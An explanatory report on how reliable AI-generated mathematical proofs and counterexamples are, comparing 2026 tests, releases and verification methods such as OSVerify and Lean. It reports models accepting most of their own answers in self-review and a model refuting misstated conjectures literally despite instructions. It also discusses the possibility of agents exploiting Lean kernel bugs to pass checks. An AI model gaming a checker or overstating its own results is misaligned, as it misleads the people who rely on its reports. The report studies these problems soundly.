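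### Misstated conjectures

A conjecture is easier to misstate than a theorem because nobody has tested its wording by proving it. An author who proves a theorem has to use its hypotheses, and will often notice if one is missing.

An author might conjecture that every network has two points with the same number of links. This is true of every network with at least two points, if no pair of points has more than one link between them. But it is false as written, because a network can have a single point. The author would have forgotten to exclude that case, and pointing it out would not settle anything they wanted to know.

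Several of the study's counterexamples are like this. Besides the trivial group, they include a single-point network that the model itself labelled a "literal counterexample". In some answers, the model added a paragraph headed "Scope", where it explained that the counterexample refuted the conjecture exactly as stated and then listed changes that would rescue it. Jenne and colleagues suspect that the changed version was sometimes what the conjecture's authors had meant.

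In such cases, the model had apparently detected that its answer might not address the intended question, yet it still returned the verdict "counterexample", despite the instruction to follow the authors' intentions. It might be better to have the model report the error, repair the statement and then try to settle the repaired version. The error report could still be useful to the authors, who would probably want to correct their paper.

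To see how common the problem was, Jenne and colleagues asked a reviewing model whether each conjecture's authors might plausibly have meant to exclude the counterexample without saying so. They found that imprecise wording accounted for a significant portion of the counterexamples in the first two passes. For instance, the reviewing model attributed one counterexample in representation theory to a "convention mismatch". According to the model, another exposed a mistake in the order of operations.

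Assumptions probably went missing for different reasons in the two passes. In the first, the model had the whole paper, so either the paper left the assumption out or the model overlooked it. In the second, the model had only an extract, which may have left out an assumption stated elsewhere in the paper.

A proof can also be correct without answering the intended question. Researchers, mainly at ETH Zurich, supplied open problems for the agent described in *ProofCouncil* (2026). In two of its responses, the agent misread the problem and correctly solved an easier version.

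### How simple the counterexamples were

A counterexample can refute what a conjecture's authors meant and still take little ingenuity to find. Jenne and colleagues had a reviewing model grade how hard it would be to find each counterexample that passed the correctness check. The lowest grade, "off-the-shelf", is for objects a specialist would routinely try first. A "standard construction" is built from such objects by familiar methods, and a "nontrivial modification" requires a choice that isn't obvious. The highest grade is "genuinely novel".

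About 60% of the counterexamples from the first two passes were off-the-shelf, and the rest were standard constructions. In the third pass, five of the six counterexamples were nontrivial modifications. The reviewing model rated none of the counterexamples as genuinely novel.

One of the off-the-shelf objects was the five-cycle, which is five points joined in a ring. It is natural to try in graph theory because it refutes many plausible claims. For example, suppose linked points must have different colours. Three points that are all linked to one another then need three colours, and the five-cycle refutes the claim that only networks containing such a triple need more than two. It has no such triple, but it still needs three colours because two would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of points.

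Mathematicians often test a conjecture on standard examples before they publish it. If one of these examples refutes the conjecture, they either did not test that example or misstated the conjecture. Both are plausible, since many open problems have not yet been attempted, as Cohn (2026) noted in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*. The mathematicians who posed a conjecture could usually say which explanation is right, and it would have been practical to ask them because there were only about 30 such counterexamples.

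### Proofs that were already available

Nine of the proofs were of conjectures that a revised version of the paper or a later preprint had already settled. Both rounds of filtering had missed these. In three of the nine cases, the model gave its own argument.

Other proofs followed almost immediately from known theorems. Some of the rest seemed original to Jenne and colleagues, but they were not specialists in the relevant fields. For other proofs, they could not tell whether the step from the cited theorems to the conjecture was routine.

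They also counted how often the models introduced their own definitions, which is one possible sign of a new idea. Of the 410 responses the models wrote over the three passes, including the unresolved ones, 340 contained no new definition. This is a rough measure, since a short proof can be original without defining anything.

A simple proof or counterexample can still be new. For example, the five-cycle is a standard example in introductory graph theory, but people may not have noticed that it refutes a recent conjecture. The fourth rate, novelty, depends only on whether someone had already settled the conjecture, while the grades for counterexamples measure how much invention the answer needed.

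### Unresolved attempts that look nearly finished

At the end, 75 conjectures remained unresolved, but the models had still produced mathematical arguments about them. The median unresolved response contained six lemmas, theorems or similar statements with proofs in the first pass, five in the second and eight in the third. Jenne and colleagues write that these responses give the impression of being close to a solution.

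Neither the length of a response nor the number of statements it proved predicted success in the next pass, so apparent progress may not show how close a model was to settling a conjecture. In later passes, models also found mistakes in earlier attempts. In one third pass, the model reported that the main inequality in the second attempt was false. In another, it ruled out a strategy that both previous attempts had proposed.

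A rating made before any attempt was slightly more informative. When a conjecture enters the dataset, a model scores how likely it is that someone will settle it soon. The average score was 0.34 for the conjectures that the solvers later proved and 0.26 for those they left unresolved. The scores of the two groups overlap too much to be of much use in predicting the outcome for any single conjecture.

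A long answer that doesn't settle the conjecture may still contain a lemma useful to a mathematician. But someone has to check which lemmas are true, and the answer's length doesn't indicate whether checking them will be worthwhile.

### How far the data reach

The study measures the first of the four rates directly and gives some evidence about the second, but we can't estimate the other two from it.

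| Condition | Evidence | Left from 200 conjectures |
|---|---|---|
| The model offers an answer | Complete count | 125 |
| The answer is correct as written | Review by the same model | About 105 |
| It settles what the author meant | A model's guess, for counterexamples only | Unknown |
| It is new | Nine proofs of conjectures already settled | Unknown |

Removing the nine would leave about 96 new results, or 48% of the sample, on the optimistic assumption that the reviewer was right about all 105 and that all of them settled what the authors meant. If counterexamples and proofs passed review at the same rate, about 59 of the 105 are counterexamples. If half of these missed the authors' meaning, which is again an invented figure, about 66 new results would remain, or a third of the sample and about half of the answers the models offered.

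Jenne and colleagues warn that their figures "should not be interpreted as rates of newly solved open problems". In other ways, the study may underestimate the true rate, because it used models from only one company and ran each of them once per conjecture, without a research harness such as Rethlas or Danus. More attempts or a better harness might have settled some of the remaining 75 conjectures.

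### The earlier trial with GPT-5.4

An earlier trial on the same dataset gives a rough idea of how quickly the models have improved. In March 2026, when OpenConjecture held 890 conjectures, its team gave GPT-5.4 the 20 that a model had rated most likely to be solvable. GPT-5.4 produced claimed solutions to six of them, two by proof and four by counterexample.

GPT-5.4 succeeded on 6 of 20 conjectures (30%), compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its first pass a few months later. If the ratings of difficulty were at all accurate, this difference understates the improvement, because GPT-5.4 attempted the conjectures rated easiest, while GPT-5.6 Sol attempted a random selection. But 20 conjectures are too few for a precise comparison, since six successes are compatible with a true rate from 12% to 54%.

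Unlike the October study, the team also tried to check some of the results in Lean. They had Codex formalise six of GPT-5.4's attempts, and Lean accepted four. In one of the other two, Codex seems to have found a mistake in the original argument. The team were not experts in the relevant fields, so they were reluctant to say how well the four formal versions matched the informal proofs.

They also asked GPT-5.4 whether each conjecture was stated precisely enough, and thought it was too strict. It often flagged notation that was only slightly ambiguous. If the models used in October have the same tendency, they may have attributed some counterexamples to imprecise wording even though those counterexamples refute the intended conjectures.

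### Comparison with other collections of problems

Counterexamples were about 1.3 times as common as proofs in the random sample, but published results show the opposite pattern. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) searched 32,944 mathematics preprints from March to August 2026 for disclosures of AI use. In the papers where AI contributed to the mathematics, they found 510 named open problems that the papers' authors described as fully resolved. Of the conjectured statements, 329 were proved and 181 disproved. Counterexamples made up an even smaller share of OpenAI's October release, which covered 372 problems. According to Leech and colleagues, 78 of its results (21%) were counterexamples.

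The choice of problems probably explains part of the difference. Many of the problems in the published papers are old, so mathematicians have had plenty of time to try the standard counterexamples. More than a quarter of those Jin and colleagues could date were from before 2000. Publication also filters out trivial answers, because someone who finds that a single-point network breaks a conjecture is more likely to tell its author than to publish a paper.

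Another large experiment suggests how much human checking can reduce a reported success rate. *Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 1,600 problems from new papers in combinatorics and algorithms. An automatic screen and a first selection left 250 promising answers for people to assess. The team estimates that about 90 of these are solutions, which is 36% of the promising answers and 6% of the problems. The faults they found in the others include missing assumptions, proofs of a weaker statement and results that were already known.

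The 6% is not directly comparable with the 62.5% from the random sample because the model was older and had no tools, and because Zámečník and colleagues counted estimated solutions, not every answer that a model offered. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) used Lean for checking and found that models settled 147 of 492 conjectures about number sequences, or 30%, with a budget of $50 per attempt.

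## How many results survive when experts or proof checkers judge them?

In the random sample of 200 conjectures, the models accepted about 84% of their own answers when they reviewed them. Mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 answers from Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia, all of which had already passed an automatic check, and found 137 of them wrong. The two experiments used different models and problems, so lenient self-review is only one possible reason for the gap, but the gap is a good reason to look at tests with a stricter judge.

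### Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom's online catalogue lists more than 1,200 problems that Paul Erdős and his collaborators posed. There, "open" means only that the catalogue's maintainers know of no solution. In a test published in early 2026, Feng and colleagues had Aletheia attempt 700 of the open problems, writing in ordinary mathematical prose. After the automatic check, 212 candidate solutions remained for experts to grade. Twelve were too ambiguous to judge.

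Besides the 137 wrong answers, the experts found 50 that were correct but trivial, or that answered a misreading of the problem. Only 13 settled a problem in a meaningful way. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work on formal mathematics, divides these 13 into five solutions that seemed new and eight solutions to problems already solved in the literature.

The counts are detailed enough to fill in all four of the rates that make up reliability.

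| Condition | Left from 700 problems | Share of the previous line |
|---|---|---|
| Aletheia offers an answer that passes the automatic check | 212 | 30% |
| The answer is correct as written | 63 | 30% |
| It settles the intended problem in a meaningful way | 13 | 21% |
| It is new | 5 | 38% |

Aletheia produced a new solution for about one problem in 140. Experts had to grade about 42 candidates for each new solution and about 16 for each meaningful solution. Most of Aletheia's answers to doctoral-level exercises were correct. It gave no answer more often on the Erdős problems, yet most of the answers it did give were wrong.

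Liu counts four new solutions instead of five. The number of new solutions is the count most likely to change, because someone may find an old paper with the same result after the experts have finished their review. The other counts are more secure, though whether a correct answer is trivial is partly a matter of taste.

### AlphaProof Nexus on 353 Erdős problems

Tsoukalas and colleagues tested AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 statements from the same catalogue that had Lean versions in a public repository, and used Lean to check the proofs. The agent proved or disproved nine of them (2.5%), at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. After each success, experts on the team checked that the Lean statement matched the original conjecture.

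The nine solutions come from seven numbered problems, because the two parts of problem 12 count separately, as do the two parts of problem 741. Two of the nine solve variants of the main problem, one of which is a generalisation that Erdős did not pose. A stricter count would therefore be a little lower.

Both parts of problem 12 had been open since 1970. The first part asks for an infinite set of whole numbers in which no number divides the sum of two larger ones. For some fixed c > 0, the set must contain at least c√N of the numbers up to N for infinitely many N.

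The agent built the set from widely separated blocks, each lying between some number P and 1.1P. Within a block, the condition holds automatically. If b and c are both larger than a, then b + c is more than 2a but at most 2.2P, which is less than 3a, so it can't be a multiple of a. The agent still had to stop numbers in early blocks from dividing sums in later ones. It did this by combining the Chinese remainder theorem, which gives numbers with prescribed remainders, with known facts about sets that contain no three evenly spaced numbers.

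Problem 125 shows why the experts' check of the statement matters. Let A be the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, which begins 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13, 27. Let B be the set of numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1, which begins 0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, 20, 21, 64. Every whole number from 0 to 61 is the sum of a number in A and a number in B, but 62 and 63 are not. The question is whether gaps like this eventually exclude almost all whole numbers.

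"Almost everything" has several possible meanings. As N grows, the proportion of numbers up to N that are such sums may keep rising and falling. The lower density is the lowest level it keeps returning to, the upper density is the highest, and the natural density exists only if the two are equal. The catalogue originally said just "density", and the Lean version used natural density. The agent found a proof for that version, and the catalogue's wording was then changed to "lower density". The agent also solved the corrected problem, by showing that the lower density is zero. The same thing happened with the first part of problem 741, where the right notion was upper density.

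The agent took longer to recover from another misread question. It proved a version, about real-valued functions, of a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, who then told the team that he had meant complex-valued functions. The agent couldn't settle that version straight away, but numerical experiments suggested a counterexample. After the team stated it in Lean, the agent proved that it works.

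### The same 492 conjectures, twice

The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists sequences such as the prime numbers, often with conjectures about them. Tsoukalas and colleagues started with 2,649 open conjectures from the encyclopedia and asked Gemini to choose 500 that were interesting and not trivial, but also not famous, and that looked suitable for automated proof. They dropped eight for technical reasons, leaving 492.

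Gemini also translated the conjectures into Lean. To catch bad translations, the agent first had to prove that the Lean definition of each sequence gave the right opening terms, such as 0, 1, 4 and 9 for the square numbers. This check could miss errors in the translation of the conjecture itself, so people also reviewed the results. They accepted 44 (9%) as correctly translated and previously unproven. Adamczewski notes that the public repository has proofs for only 38 of them.

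In August 2026 Adamczewski, a researcher at Epoch AI, released OEIS Open, a test that gives the same Lean statements to general-purpose models. Each model gets a command line, a text editor and a tool that reports its remaining budget, and it can settle a conjecture by proving either the conjecture or its negation. With one attempt per conjecture and a limit of $50 per attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% of the conjectures, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%.

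On a random subset of 100 conjectures, with the spending limit raised to $200, scores ranged from 29% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 44% for Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43%, but with only 100 conjectures, chance alone could easily move either of the top two scores by five points, so the difference between them isn't meaningful. Neither a more elaborate harness nor access to 476,000 mathematics papers improved the results. Each tenfold increase in spending added roughly ten percentage points.

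Successful attempts cost $6 to $10 on average, depending on the model. AlphaProof Nexus had spent roughly $10 per success, so the newer models did better without spending more on each conjecture they solved. These averages exclude failed attempts. If each of Claude Opus 4.8's 345 failed attempts used its full $50 budget, the cost including failures was about $127 per theorem.

Even a score that depends on Lean can change slightly when the proofs are rechecked. When Adamczewski ran the proofs behind Opus's 147 successes through another checking program, five no longer counted because of a defect in how those conjectures were written in Lean. Two other proofs, which the first program had rejected because it ran out of computing resources, turned out to be valid, bringing the total to 144.

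The bigger uncertainty is in the translations. Adamczewski did not review them again, and thinks some are probably wrong and that wrong ones are likely to be easier to settle. People had reviewed only the 44 that AlphaProof Nexus solved. The 30% therefore measures how often a model proved or disproved the statement as written in Lean, whereas the earlier 9% also includes a human judgement that the statement was the right one. This difference could explain some of the apparent improvement, though a great many translations would have to be bad to explain all of it.

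Most of the conjectures had probably received little attention. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and 47% are about sequences whose entries in the encyclopedia have no links or references.

### First Proof

Nobody knows how many of the problems in the Erdős and OEIS tests can feasibly be solved. First Proof avoids this weakness because its organisers had already answered all ten questions. They had not published the proofs, so models should not have been able to look them up.

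OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten questions of the first round in February 2026. The questions come from specialised fields and need complete arguments, so the answers are hard to grade without experts. At least a couple had been open for years before the organisers solved them.

OpenAI initially thought that six of its model's answers were probably right. It changed its mind about one after the organisers' commentary and discussion by other mathematicians, and experts have broadly accepted the other five. For some questions, people at OpenAI picked the best of several attempts, so the result doesn't measure how often a single attempt succeeds.

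Aletheia did slightly better. A majority of assessors accepted six of its answers, although they disagreed about one, and it gave no answer to the other four questions. This is a much better record than on the Erdős problems, where most of its answers were wrong. Both systems solved three of the same questions, so together they solved eight of the ten. A mathematician using both would have done noticeably better than with either one, if someone could tell which answers were right.

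Ten questions are too few to measure Aletheia's success rate precisely. If they were a random sample of questions of this kind, its six successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. A second round in June 2026 used ten new unpublished questions, again graded by experts. *From Solvers to Research* notes that First Proof has also released referee reports, which let outsiders see the reasons for a verdict.

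The experts also found attribution errors. Lean cannot detect these because it checks whether a step is valid and has no record of who thought of it.

OpenAI has faced similar complaints about its own releases. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge, mathematicians had criticised earlier releases for sloppy writing and weak attribution. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that in August 2026 some experts accused the company of research misconduct over its ten new results, all of which had Lean certificates.

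### Ten results without a denominator

OpenAI selected those ten results from the work of an early version of Astra. One of them settles a conjecture by Eugène Ehrhart about the largest possible volume of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. The conjecture gives this maximum for every dimension. In the plane, it is an area of 4.5.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, at the prices OpenAI charged for its Sol model. Willison (2026) read this as a limit of $2,000 per problem, which would make the total up to ten times as high, but OpenAI's wording supports the lower figure. After the solutions were found, people wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model translated them into Lean.

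The company did not publish how many problems the model failed to solve, as Willison noted. The ten it solved could have come from twenty attempts or two thousand. The Lean certificates are strong evidence that the proofs are correct, but they don't show how often the model succeeds.

### What OpenAI counted in October

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 did give the number of problems behind its 722 manuscripts, roughly 4,000. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), all but two of the papers each came from a single prompt to a single agent. One exception was a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central question in algebraic geometry about which topological features of a variety come from smaller varieties inside it. The other was a paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which a person had edited for readability.

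The figures from this release are easy to confuse, because reports have used several different units.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 | Problems that OpenAI gave the model |
| 372 | Families of related results |
| 722 | Manuscripts on the day of release |
| 719 | Manuscripts left after three withdrawals |
| 300 | Main results with a Lean version, out of 719 manuscripts |

A family often has more than one paper. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website that covers part of the release, lists 188 papers in 103 families. The full release averages almost two papers per family.

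Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of 9.3%, but many of the families do not contain a full solution. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI presents 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 5.9% of the problems tried. This assumes that each family corresponds to one of the 4,000 problems, and the true rate would be somewhat different if some families cover several. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. Those earlier problems may have been easier, or OpenAI may have counted successes differently.

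Reports also disagree about how many results Lean has checked. Signal Desk gives 300 out of 719 manuscripts, or 42%, and Leech and colleagues also give 42%. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reports only 162 out of 722, which would be 22%. The 162 is most likely a number of families. It is 44% of the 372 families, and 300 results in 162 families would be about 1.9 per family, close to the average for the whole release. The number may also have grown between the two reports, since OpenAI said it would add more Lean versions as it got them.

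OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives three hours of computation for an average result, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate to cost between $100 and $1,000. This estimate also excludes failed attempts. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the total would be between about $1,100 and $11,000 for each family of results.

### Three withdrawals in one day

OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean version could have problems, and the first ones appeared almost immediately. On 7 October it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. One of the three concerned a case of the Hodge conjecture in dimension eight for abelian varieties,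 which are higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves.

By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 other manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level. In total, 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) were known to need repair or withdrawal because of an error. The true error rate is at least this high, but 2.4% is probably a poor estimate of it because mathematicians could have read only a small part of the release carefully in four days. In the Aletheia test, by contrast, experts graded every candidate.

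The withdrawals also show that errors in a release like this are not independent, because some of the most striking papers rest on others. One 62-page manuscript concerns whether an algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have a solution in fractions. It depends on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three papers had, say, a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that the final theorem is proved would be about 86%.

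The result about the zeta function is easier to trust. The paper proves that the function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. Mathematicians could previously rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region at the edge of the strip where they might lie. The argument takes 199 pages, but the Lean statement of the theorem is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's standard definition of the zeta function, so a reader can confirm in a few minutes that it is the right statement. Someone outside OpenAI has already repeated the computer check. The November proof of the full Riemann hypothesis makes this result less important, but it is still a good example of a long AI proof that can be checked fairly easily.

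Several mathematicians told The Verge that the release's Lean statements did not consistently match the claims in the papers, and Leech and colleagues write that nobody had yet confirmed the match. Brendan Hassett, an algebraic geometer at Brown University, said that the paper he was best placed to judge made little sense on a quick reading. Kevin Buzzard said readers can study work that may be wrong, wait for someone else to study it first, or wait for a Lean version.

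OpenAI disclosed more than it had in August, partly on the advice of a group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, but it did not publish the list of 4,000 problems. Without the list, outsiders cannot tell whether the failures were mostly famous problems or mostly routine ones, or test another model on the same problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that mathematicians also objected to having to assess discoveries from a system they cannot use.

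### The results side by side

| Test | Problems | Who or what judged | Accepted or released | Share | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, Erdős problems | 700 | Experts | 13, of which 5 new | 1.9%, or 0.7% new | Not given |
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | 353 | Lean; experts checked solved statements | 9 | 2.5% | A few hundred dollars per problem |
| AlphaProof Nexus, OEIS | 492 | Lean; people reviewed the solved conjectures | 44 | 9% | About $10 per success |
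| OEIS Open, three models | 492 | Lean | Up to 147 | 22–30% | At most $50 per attempt |
| OEIS Open, subset | 100 | Lean | 29 to 44 | 29–44% | At most $200 per attempt |
| First Proof, first round, OpenAI | 10 | Experts | About 5 | About 50% | Not given |
| First Proof, first round, Aletheia | 10 | Experts, by majority | 6 | 60% | Not given |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Not disclosed | Lean | 10 | Unknown | About $2,000 in total |
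| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 | Lean, for about 42% of main results | 372 families released | 9.3% | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |

The "Share" column is not a reliable ranking. Aletheia scored 60% on First Proof and 1.9% on the Erdős problems in tests held within a few months of each other. Much of the difference must come from the questions. First Proof used questions that mathematicians had recently answered, while an Erdős problem may be open because it is extremely hard. AlphaProof Nexus also did more than three times as well on the OEIS conjectures as on the Erdős problems. Gemini had chosen those OEIS conjectures partly because they looked suitable for automated proof.

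The experts were also stricter than Lean. They rejected 50 of Aletheia's answers because they were trivial or based on a misreading of the problem, but Lean would have accepted those answers if someone had translated them faithfully. Including them would raise Aletheia's score on the Erdős problems from 1.9% to 9%. OpenAI's 9.3% for October happens to be close to that, but it includes partial solutions, and no outside judge has assessed most of them. OpenAI's problems may well have been harder, too. According to Leech and colleagues, the apparent proofs cover 90 problems from an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics.

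The tests also differ in date and budget. The models in the table span most of 2026, when models improved quickly. A $50 limit rules out proofs that a $200 limit allows, and OpenAI published no limit for its October attempts.

The two OEIS experiments come closest to a fair comparison because they used the same 492 Lean statements. General-purpose models with simple tools settled up to three times as many conjectures as a specialised agent had a few months earlier. But the general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were also newer. They came out in April and May 2026, while the specialised agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, so the effect of a better model can't be separated from that of a simpler harness.

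## How can an agent's proof be checked?

Experts found 137 of Aletheia's answers to Erdős problems wrong after an automatic reviewer had approved them, so a model's approval is weak evidence that a proof is correct. Stronger checks take more work and still miss some problems. Even Lean, which verifies every step of a proof, can't detect that a theorem differs from the one its author intended or that someone has already published it.

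### Review by a second model

The simplest check is to ask a model whether the finished proof is correct, which takes little effort and can work quickly. On 20 November 2026, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of various AI models.

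Model review is less dependable when a model also wrote the proof. If the model that wrote the proof gets the hypotheses of a theorem wrong, a second copy may well make the same mistake and accept the step. Adding more copies doesn't help much. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a model judge each proof up to 64 times and rejected the proofs that drew the most objections. With a cap on the share of correct proofs that could be wrongly rejected, the share of wrong proofs caught generally rose over the first few dozen votes and then levelled off.

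More votes give a better estimate of how often the model objects to a proof, but they do not change that rate. Suppose it objects to a wrong proof in 30% of its reviews and to a correct proof in 40%. Adding votes will not make the wrong proof look worse than the correct one. A model from another company may have different weaknesses, although models trained on much the same papers can share misconceptions.

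### OSVerify: one agent proposes errors, another validates them

Nie and colleagues built their own system, OSVerify, on the idea that judging a specific objection is easier than finding one. Its first agent, the proposer, reads the whole proof and looks for possible errors. It then splits the proof in two, splits each half again, and searches every piece while still having access to the full text. The proposer is meant to miss as few errors as possible, so many of its objections are trivial or mistaken.

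The second agent, the validator, classifies each objection separately as not real, minor or substantial. In the main experiments, it judged each objection 16 times. OSVerify rejects the proof if the share of "substantial" verdicts on any objection reaches a set threshold.

Splitting the work this way made a clear difference on research-level proofs written for the First Proof questions. When the model judged whole proofs, it ranked a randomly chosen wrong proof as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one 68% of the time. When it judged individual objections, it ranked a substantial one above an insubstantial one 90% of the time. The table shows how many wrong proofs each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the correct ones. The team chose a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate problems beyond what a model can do reliably.

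| Test set | Wrong and correct proofs | 16 votes on the whole proof | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition) | 58 and 50 | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 163 and 37 | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 59 and 35 | 36% | 58% | 62% |

If an expert had 1,000 candidate proofs, of which 50 were correct (an invented share), the results in the last row would mean reading about 14 proofs for each correct one after voting, and about nine after OSVerify. That would save a good deal of work, but most of the proofs that pass would still be wrong. The true saving may be a little smaller, because Nie and colleagues set the thresholds using the same proofs on which they report these results.

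OSVerify was also run with stronger models on real papers. Its best-known success was with the Manin constant proof. The human authors and twelve rounds of review by Claude and GPT-6 models had all missed a mistake in an early draft. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found it and suggested fixes for the three places it affected. The procedure therefore seems to have mattered more than the strength of the model. However, one run of OSVerify involves many separate calls to the model, so it may have used more computation than an ordinary round of review.

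Liu describes a similar case, a manuscript by Q. Tang on a conjecture that Kamnitzer posed in 2022. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and Codex reviewed it, but OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT and Codex are all from OpenAI, so the missed errors are consistent with models of the same kind sharing blind spots.

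OSVerify also found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it reviewed, including papers on unit distances and the four-dimensional Kakeya problem. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

All of these cases come from OSVerify's developers, one of whom, Shurui Liu, also co-wrote the Manin paper. Finding errors in 11 papers out of 11 is impressive, but it would help to know how many false alarms the experts had to dismiss, and to see someone outside the team run OSVerify on papers of their own choosing. Still, Liu estimates that a review takes one to five hours and less than a tenth of a weekly subscription allowance, so OSVerify is worth trying before asking a specialist to read a proof.

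### Independent recomputation

Some results need no referee because anyone can check them by computation. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows are perpendicular, meaning that multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives zero. The rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) form a small one. Liu reports that in August 2026 Levent Alpöge and two colleagues, assisted by Claude, announced Hadamard matrices for all twelve sizes below 2,000 for which none was known. The smallest has 668 rows. A program can check it by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, whatever method Claude helped use to find it. This takes about 149 million multiplications, which a laptop can do easily.

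Recomputation works best when the second program shares as little as possible with the first. Rerunning an agent's code will reproduce any bug in it, which is why Pixton wrote his own code for genus 25. It is even better to use a different method. In the geometry of curves, for example, one can often compute an intersection number both from a recursion and from a closed formula, and a mistake in one is unlikely to produce the same wrong number in the other.

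Recomputation can find errors in a theorem about infinitely many cases, but it can't prove the theorem. Pólya's conjecture about prime factors, for example, holds for more than 900 million consecutive bounds before it fails. But a false lemma in an agent's proof often fails much earlier. It makes sense to test every lemma in small cases as well as the final theorem, because the theorem may be true even if a lemma in its proof is false.

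### Refereeing by specialists

A specialist can catch errors that a program or a model would probably miss. Specialists can tell which conventions an author left out and which "new" construction is an old one under another name. Their review of the First Proof answers also showed how easily an agent's proof can omit credit to earlier work. Specialists also know which parts of a proof should be difficult. If an argument for Faber's conjecture worked the same way for every genus, a geometer could reject it without locating the error, because the conjecture is false in genus 25.

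Specialists are less dependable on long routine calculations because their attention flags. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in October because of a sign error. Human referees also miss mistakes in ordinary papers. Nie and colleagues report that OSVerify found errors in papers published in leading journals, and that some authors revised their papers as a result.

Specialists' time is also limited. A referee may spend months checking a paper that an agent wrote in an afternoon. It therefore makes sense to give specialists proofs that have already passed quicker checks, with a short guide to the hardest steps.

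### What Lean guarantees

Lean turns a proof into one expression, usually a very large one. Its kernel checks that every part of the expression follows from Lean's rules and a short list of axioms, regardless of how long the proof is or who wrote it. If the author skipped a step with the placeholder "sorry", it appears when a user has Lean list the axioms the theorem depends on. A complete proof normally depends on at most three standard axioms.

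The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. The kernel accepted the proof because of a bug, and an older version of nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it because of an unrelated bug. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, reports that Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of receiving a short example of the problem. The nanoda bug had been fixed a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

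Lawrence Paulson, a pioneer of the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel had missed. Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with their own proofs of correctness. De Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, and proved that it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory is contradictory. A compiler bug could still undermine the checker, so there is also a version in another programming language. Users can run all of these checkers with one command.

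There is little sign so far that agents cheat in this way unprompted. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless asked to. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* nevertheless treats unreviewed AI proofs as potentially malicious and recommends a stricter procedure for them than for a colleague's honest attempt.

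That procedure uses a tool called comparator. A person supplies one file with the statement to be proved, and the agent supplies another with the proof. According to the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a successful run guarantees that the agent has proved exactly the supplied statement, that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. The result applies to the original conjecture only if the statement in the first file expresses it correctly.

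### False and empty statements

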